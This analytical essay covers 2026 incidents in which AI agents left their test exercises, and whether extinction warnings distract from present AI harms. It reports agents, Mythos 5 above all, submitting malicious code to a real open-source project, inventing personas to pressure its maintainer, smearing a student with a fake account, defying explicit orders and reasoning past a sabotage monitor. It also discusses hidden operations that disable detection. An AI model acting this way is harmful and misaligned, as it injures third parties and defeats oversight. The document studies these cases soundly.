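In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol.

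In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get into its target through a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer, and the agent used a fake account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found that no harm resulted but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

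AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute accepted part of the blame, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

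### Implementation failure or early loss of control?

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal treats the incidents as failures of implementation. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers on environmental controversies, argue that OpenAI's training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards off. The writers compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos likewise wrote that the Hugging Face case was more about containment than about the attacker, and he repeats this view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes also treats the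 problem as one of implementation.

Cotra reads the same events as an early stage of losing control. Shortly after the METR report appeared, she wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. Nate Soares reads the attack similarly.

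Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, though she is not predicting a takeover within months. Such an operation might then disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. By the time people noticed, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

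Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and it is unclear what it measures. The remaining steps may be much harder than those the agents have already taken. She thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people, but that is a guess about something they did not attempt. In the week the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool even the scorer they had imagined.

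If training rewarded cheating, as the Breakthrough Journal essay claims, then agents that cheated in new settings were pursuing goals their makers did not intend. That is what misalignment means, yet the essay calls the concept incoherent because people apply the word both to models that obey a harmful order and to models that break a rule. The claim about training is also less certain than the essay suggests. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, and Anthropic looked for the cause of its own models' biased reasoning but found no single one.

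The two readings lead to different expectations. If poor implementation is the whole explanation, models should stop the behaviour once somebody tells them the limits or shows them that a target is real, and ordinary safeguards should catch those that don't. If people are beginning to lose control, the behaviour should persist after such corrections, become more common as models improve, and weaken the safeguards.

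### Did clearer warnings change what the models did?

Unclear instructions cannot fully explain what happened at OpenAI, because the agents had explicit orders to use only one method, discussed those orders at length and worked hard to get around them. By contrast, when Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake seems to have been largely about whether it had permission, and better instructions could correct that.

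Mythos 5 did not respond this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the British institute's replays of its own incident. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nothing it did could reach the internet.

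After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Supporters of the implementation reading can point out that the direct prohibition worked 22 times out of 25. The British institute had not given the agents such an instruction, and the later result suggests that it would have helped. But with only 25 samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, which is too high for a system that can attack strangers. People also can't write a prohibition for every harmful thing an agent might try. In unforeseen situations, they have to rely on the model to hold back once it has evidence of harm, and in these replays that evidence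 made no difference.

Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

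Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have produced bad reasons for thinking a person was real, yet all the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It occurred more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain it.

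The evidence is limited because it consists largely of what the models wrote about themselves. The replays were also simulations, and a model might have detected this. Detection is a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, because the model had behaved the same way when the maintainer was real.

### Did ordinary safeguards work?

Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three intrusions it had studied in depth. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three, and its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, also reliably caught this kind of behaviour. This is strong evidence for the Breakthrough Journal's view that releasing a model with normal protections is very different from testing one without them.

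But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This kind of safeguard is less independent than it looks, since the faulty reasoning that leads the model to attack also hides the attack from the monitor.

### Do newer models behave better?

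The British researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each, an agent had already failed several times at a cybersecurity task and could try to attack an uninvolved third party. The researchers measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and recorded the most common stated reasons when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
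|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

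Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's became worse with each release. So greater capability does not always lead to more of this behaviour, but it does not eliminate it either. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because it ran into practical difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further.

Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was shown were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real ones. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that someone might be testing its alignment, while newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. The newer models may have better motives, or they may be better at recognising a test, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

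The figures also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's recreation of a faulty exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time and Mythos 5 about 80%. Anthropic also replayed the British incident, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 came out worst every time, so it probably was unusually reckless. But Opus 5 scored 1% in one set of scenarios and about 30% in another, and nobody can say which figure better predicts its behavior in an untested situation.

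### Why the same incident supports both readings

Each of these attacks needed both a model that would go beyond its task and a set-up that allowed it to. Anthropic thinks its four intrusions would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, but it also considers the models misaligned. People who want to prevent the same accident will naturally look at the isolation, while those who want to know what the model will do the next time a safeguard fails will look at the model.

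The implementation reading explains why the damage happened in these cases better than it justifies not worrying about the models. The testers made avoidable mistakes, the attacks stopped once people cut off access, and known safeguards would have blocked several of them. But Mythos 5 kept attacking despite plain evidence of harm, and the Hugging Face agents knowingly broke the rules. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, so the problem isn't confined to one company's training.

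If loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, none of these incidents qualifies. The British institute stopped its agents within an hour of noticing them, and Hugging Face shut out the ones attacking it. The incidents were harder to notice than to stop. Noticing took three days in the British test, and Anthropic found the January intrusion only in August, although the model had not tried to hide it.

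The incidents also don't show how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs in the British test. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. These results come from very different conditions, and neither measures how often an agent would misbehave if a company left it to run its accounts.

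### What the incidents leave open about superintelligence

The incidents bear on the second step of the classic argument for worry, which predicts that a system with an ordinary goal will seek power as a means to it. The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern when they collected passwords, computing resources and administrative access because these were useful for passing a test. LeCun is right that this can happen without anyone giving a machine a desire to dominate, but he takes the absence of such a desire as a reason not to worry.

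Self-preservation, which the same step predicts, was much less evident. Agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results, and several crashed or ended their own runs. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the models had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which may explain this behavior. The agents did not act like the machines in the thought experiments, which protect themselves so that they can finish their own jobs.

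These systems were also far from superintelligent. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to bypass a check that did not exist, and a student and a project maintainer defeated Mythos 5's attempt at deception. The incidents do not show either that a more capable system would fail or that it would have worse aims.

The most relevant evidence would be a system resisting after people had noticed it and tried to stop it. A little evidence on this comes from 13 July, when Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access. Some of those still running waited for the service to return, and one posted a note that its login no longer worked. This is mildly reassuring about those agents, but they seem not to have understood that anyone was shutting them out, and a superintelligence probably would understand that.

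## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms or prompt useful action?

The break-ins of summer 2026 drew far less public attention than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September and accompanying warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Critics of extinction talk think such vivid predictions draw attention away from the damage AI does now. Those who make the predictions hope that fear of the worst outcome will finally push governments to act.

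### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for it in *Scientific American* in 2023. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise critics as arguing that talk about what AI might one day do diverts attention from harms it has already done, and that this suits technology companies. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Timnit Gebru also questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then switch to warning about its dangers.

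O'Sullivan argues more broadly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that while people debate whether a future machine might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He thinks it is no accident that money, researchers and regulation follow people's attention.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards has explained how warnings of extinction might distract from present harms. In a passage quoted in *Promoting x-risks from AI as a global priority is likely to*, he says that politicians remember only a few points from any meeting and will certainly remember extinction. They will then remember it in place of another point, which could have been a warning against using biased models to decide on mortgages.

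In a single meeting, discussion of extinction could plausibly displace discussion of AI's present harms, but it might just as easily displace a topic unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. A politician alarmed about extinction might also hire an adviser on AI, who would then bring up present harms, such as those in mortgage lending.

### What extinction talk is supposed to cause

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four claims about extinction talk: that it attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

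Swoboda and colleagues attribute the rise in investment to ChatGPT and think the extra money could also pay for work on present problems. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they typically played down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues infer that technology executives owe their influence to the power and money they already had.

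They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. One of their examples is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because Google could hardly have ignored such a public embarrassment. The requests companies make when they can choose the subject would be more revealing. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023), Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said that OpenAI's calls for regulation always limited the rules, for example to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, and so left out everything the company was already selling. If she is right, at least one company exploited talk of the future, though this doesn't show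 that legislators went along with it.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. That example is now dated, because by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But the bill would be a distraction only if Sanders and his colleagues did less about other harms as a result.

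Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group is not entirely neutral.

People who argue that extinction warnings do not distract from present harms rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. It found that Google searches related to AI ethics and present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on those harms continued to receive funding. This evidence is now three years old and covers only the first months after the warnings became prominent. Interest in AI in general was also rising at the time, so present harms might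 have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

An experiment can deal with that problem because researchers can show warnings to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

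Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

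Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four P-values below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance alone. They therefore adjusted the P-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

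| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
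| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. The third study did not clearly confirm the effect on immediate harm.

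Only the second study's result on impact supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P-value narrowly missed the cut-off for significance. They also rated those harms as more likely, but that result was much weaker. The larger third study found no drop in impact. Its margin of error, inferred from the P-value, is about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The two studies differ by more than chance would usually produce. This may be because of the British participants, or because each person in the second study rated only one statement of each kind.

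The article's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. That finding is still useful, because experiments of this size would probably have detected it if reading about extinction made people much less worried about bias or job losses.

In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they gave both about the same score for impact. Anyone who took extinction literally would rate its impact above that of biased software, so many participants may not have been picturing everyone dying.

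### Money, researchers and laws

Critics mostly worry about diversion over years and among people with power, which a single exposure to five headlines cannot test. The participants had no budget to divide, career to choose or bill to draft. Richards's argument, for instance, is about what politicians remember after a meeting. Testing it would require briefing some politicians with a warning of extinction and others without one, then comparing what each group did about bias.

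Some evidence about researchers comes from Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar's review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, described in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025). Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Most were about engineering problems and cybersecurity, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a specific way to make AI safer.

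Kasirzadeh worries that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. The review suggests that this had not happened in published research by late 2023, because annual publications on AI safety had been growing since 2016 and nearly all the work was practical. But the review covers only a few months after the extinction statement of May 2023, and papers take time to write and review. It also leaves out work that companies and non-profits publish themselves, where concern about extinction may be more common.

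The evidence on funding is weaker. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement have given significant funding to AI safety, and he argues that young researchers follow the money and prestige. He is probably right that funding affects what people study. But he gives no figures showing that these donors would otherwise have funded research on AI's present harms, such as warehouse surveillance. If they would have spent the money on malaria nets instead, that research has lost no funding.

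Both sides cite the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Swoboda and colleagues treat it as evidence against distraction because it covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan treats it as evidence of distraction because its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. He is right that a mention of civil rights is worth less than an enforceable duty. But the law Biden used could also explain the imbalance. He imposed those duties under the Defense Production Act, which concerns national defence and gave him no similar power over hiring or lending. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

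More recent events give the hypothesis little support. Present harms did not gain attention when governments dropped the subject of extinction at the Paris summit in 2025, and attention to them did not vanish when the subject returned. In October 2026, a month after the resignation, data centres featured prominently in major American political races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nobody has measured what would have happened without the warnings, so they may have diverted a modest amount of money or legislative time.

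### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Some critics go further and say that companies issue the warnings because they profit from them. O’Sullivan argues that executives who say their product might end the world make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to build it, which justifies enormous investment and keeps outsiders away from decisions. A 2026 column at ITWeb compares the industry to tobacco companies that worked to weaken public health measures and complains that AI's dangers have become another reason to ask for money.

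Some evidence supports the charge. O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said it could not rely on his candour, but employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire him. He returned within days, and most of the board members who had opposed him left. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later helped to found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). These events give reason to doubt that a company will restrain itself because its leaders have talked about extinction.

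But this doesn't show that talk of extinction is a sales technique. If frightening people were good for business, investors in AI and the companies that supply it would have good reason to encourage the fear, yet some of the most prominent argue against it or against acting on it. Brockman's partners in the fund were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Andreessen has called fears of extinction overblown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, has become one of the most outspoken opponents of a slowdown.

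Critics also give contradictory accounts of why companies issue these warnings. Some say the warnings attract investment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that others suspect companies are calling for a slowdown because they want an excuse to spend less. Either could be true of a particular executive at a particular time, but a theory of motive that fits both more and less spending is hard to test.

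Many people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives, as Swoboda and colleagues note, and Hinton had already given up his job at Google. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, although he needed to stay six months to receive any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. People can also want influence or fame, but leaving before he received shares is good evidence that Coxon was not trying to raise the company's value.

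In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2026 that public debate has been limited to two possibilities, that the danger is real or that the warnings are a trick. They think the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of what the safety movement says about preparation. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments did not prepare. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments have not carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think society is similarly unready for a large cyberattack, and they want experts to study Amodei's claim that swarms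 of AI agents could take over the whole internet. They understand why people who see this neglect want to issue more urgent warnings, but they doubt that such warnings produce better policy.

The pandemic example also suggests that calm warnings about AI might be ignored. Governments ignored most of the pandemic warnings, even though they were sober, numerical and well grounded, the kind that critics of extinction talk recommend.

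At least one warning probably backfired. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of building a superintelligence, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build it. But the book had this effect on a few rich and technically ambitious readers, so it is weak evidence of how voters or legislators respond.

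### Which messages move people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand action on AI, tested 18 short messages it had written, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician.

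Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving high marks to every message, as many would if they rated each one separately.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last with most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

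Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued OpenAI.

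The result is more credible because the researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and would presumably have preferred to find that warning of it works. But the test only compares messages with each other, so even the theme that ranked last could still persuade people to sign a petition. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they followed through.

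Wording matters too. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. The other two averaged zero, meaning people chose them as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages on extinction, it's hard to be sure how much of their poor result comes from the subject and how much from the wording.

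People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be compelling without giving people a reason to write to a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing the United States after a nuclear war. They answer that viewers already knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that explanation is right, warnings about AI may become more persuasive as people see more examples of AI systems doing dangerous things. The message test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

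### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

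Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Texas Public Radio credits Coxon's claims with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slower pace.

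Coxon's accusation was less specific than the headlines suggested. Mint reported that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that as the pressure grew, the race would force companies to cut corners. Coxon is well placed to make that prediction, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other forecast.

Prospect complains that it received very little. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter only expressed astonishment. Emily Bender objected that journalists trusted anyone from inside the industry as an expert, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and ignored its critics or treated them as token sceptics. She has a point, since knowing how to train a model does not make somebody an expert on how governments or armies would respond to it. This distraction differs from the one that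 Hoes and Gilardi tested, because warnings of extinction might leave the public just as worried about bias and still change whom journalists ask about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the episode as proof that the media favour warnings of extinction over better-grounded concerns. They estimate that the attacks by AI agents in the summer received orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon. They think this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, while the idea of extinction is visceral.

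But the public had largely ignored the attacks for weeks before Coxon said anything, so his warning cannot have caused that neglect. It may even have drawn attention to the attacks. Fortune, Mint and Texas Public Radio all described the summer's break-ins in their reports on his resignation and the argument that followed. Many people probably first heard of these attacks, the best-documented failures of AI control, through coverage of his warning about extinction.

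The episode doesn't refute the message test, because Coxon attracted attention, whereas the test measured what would make people act. A view on X can mean that somebody read every word or scrolled past. Coxon was also an insider who had given up his job, and he spoke a few weeks after AI agents had attacked real companies. An anonymous sentence in a survey has neither that background nor that timing.

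Warnings of extinction have prompted at least one person who didn't believe them to call for action. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks superintelligence is an illusion. But he began calling for outside intervention after Anthropic employees implied that they were willing to risk a catastrophe to achieve their vision. He thinks people who talk like that will never act reasonably. Newport was responding to what the warnings revealed about the companies, which can alarm even someone who rejects their predictions.

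People who believe in the danger also disagree about how bluntly to describe it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. They wrote a milder bill, which the legislature weakened further before the veto. One drafter concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial, so Soares's advice must have been wrong. Soares thinks people in his field are too timid. Nobody knows how a blunter bill would have done, so we can't tell from the veto who is right.

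### Concern and salience

Most Americans express concern about AI in polls. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times.

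Most American voters were uneasy about AI long before Coxon became known. In a 2023 YouGov poll reported by Vox, 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The wording differs between polls, so the figures do not show a decline. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a moderate rise in concern, with 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier.

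AI has extremely low salience, meaning that people rank it far below other issues. In Gallup polls cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, only about half a percent of people name AI or advances in computer technology as the most important issue, and most of those are probably thinking of something like a local data centre. Going by the Quinnipiac figure, roughly 146 people worry that AI could threaten humanity for every one who puts it first. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In late October 2026, after two months of argument about extinction, voters' leading priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

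The gap between concern and salience helps explain why politicians can ignore large majorities. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he could keep opposing a slowdown and lose few votes if hardly anyone bases their vote on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when salience is low, organised interests and officials have more influence over policy than the public does. That favours companies with large lobbying budgets. It also means that a warning can affect policy by persuading a few legislators or chief executives, even if it doesn't persuade many voters.

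The polls give no sign that people are choosing between present and future dangers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults taken about a week after Coxon resigned, when any distraction should have been strongest. Most worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others.

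People answering these questions could call everything important, so the results might not show a trade-off that appears only when someone has to choose. Legislators have to choose because their time is limited and every bill draws opposition. The CBS poll gives them some idea of what the public would accept. Very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought the country needed it to compete and expected it to bring medical discoveries. They wanted companies to slow down, and they didn't trust those companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own.

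## Where do the two views recommend different policies?

Both sides support most of the measures in the first American laws aimed at the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for and respond to severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting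 in 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. The AI Futures Project also wants all three, plus international cooperation, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

People who see AI as a normal technology want incident reports so that companies can learn from each other's accidents. People who expect superintelligence also hope the reports will reveal misaligned behaviour while the systems are still weak enough to correct. A good report on the Hugging Face attack would serve both purposes.

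All three laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would not have required any hospital to report the cases its sepsis tool missed, so anyone mainly concerned with implementation should also want reporting rules for the organisations that use AI.

### Ordinary harms that add up

Researchers usually treat AI's present harms and the danger of extinction as separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. She uses the term "decisive risk" for the familiar danger that a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. In what she calls an "accumulative risk", many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

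Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made people distrust almost everything they see, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and people are too suspicious of each other and their governments to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

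One objection is that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how COVID spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Connections also let less damaged regions send help, and the world recovered from COVID.

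Critics might also say that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to monitor them for early signs of trouble. But nobody knows how much damage a society can absorb, and she leaves that question to later research. Her argument is more convincing in the weaker form she also allows, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity could eventually recover from.

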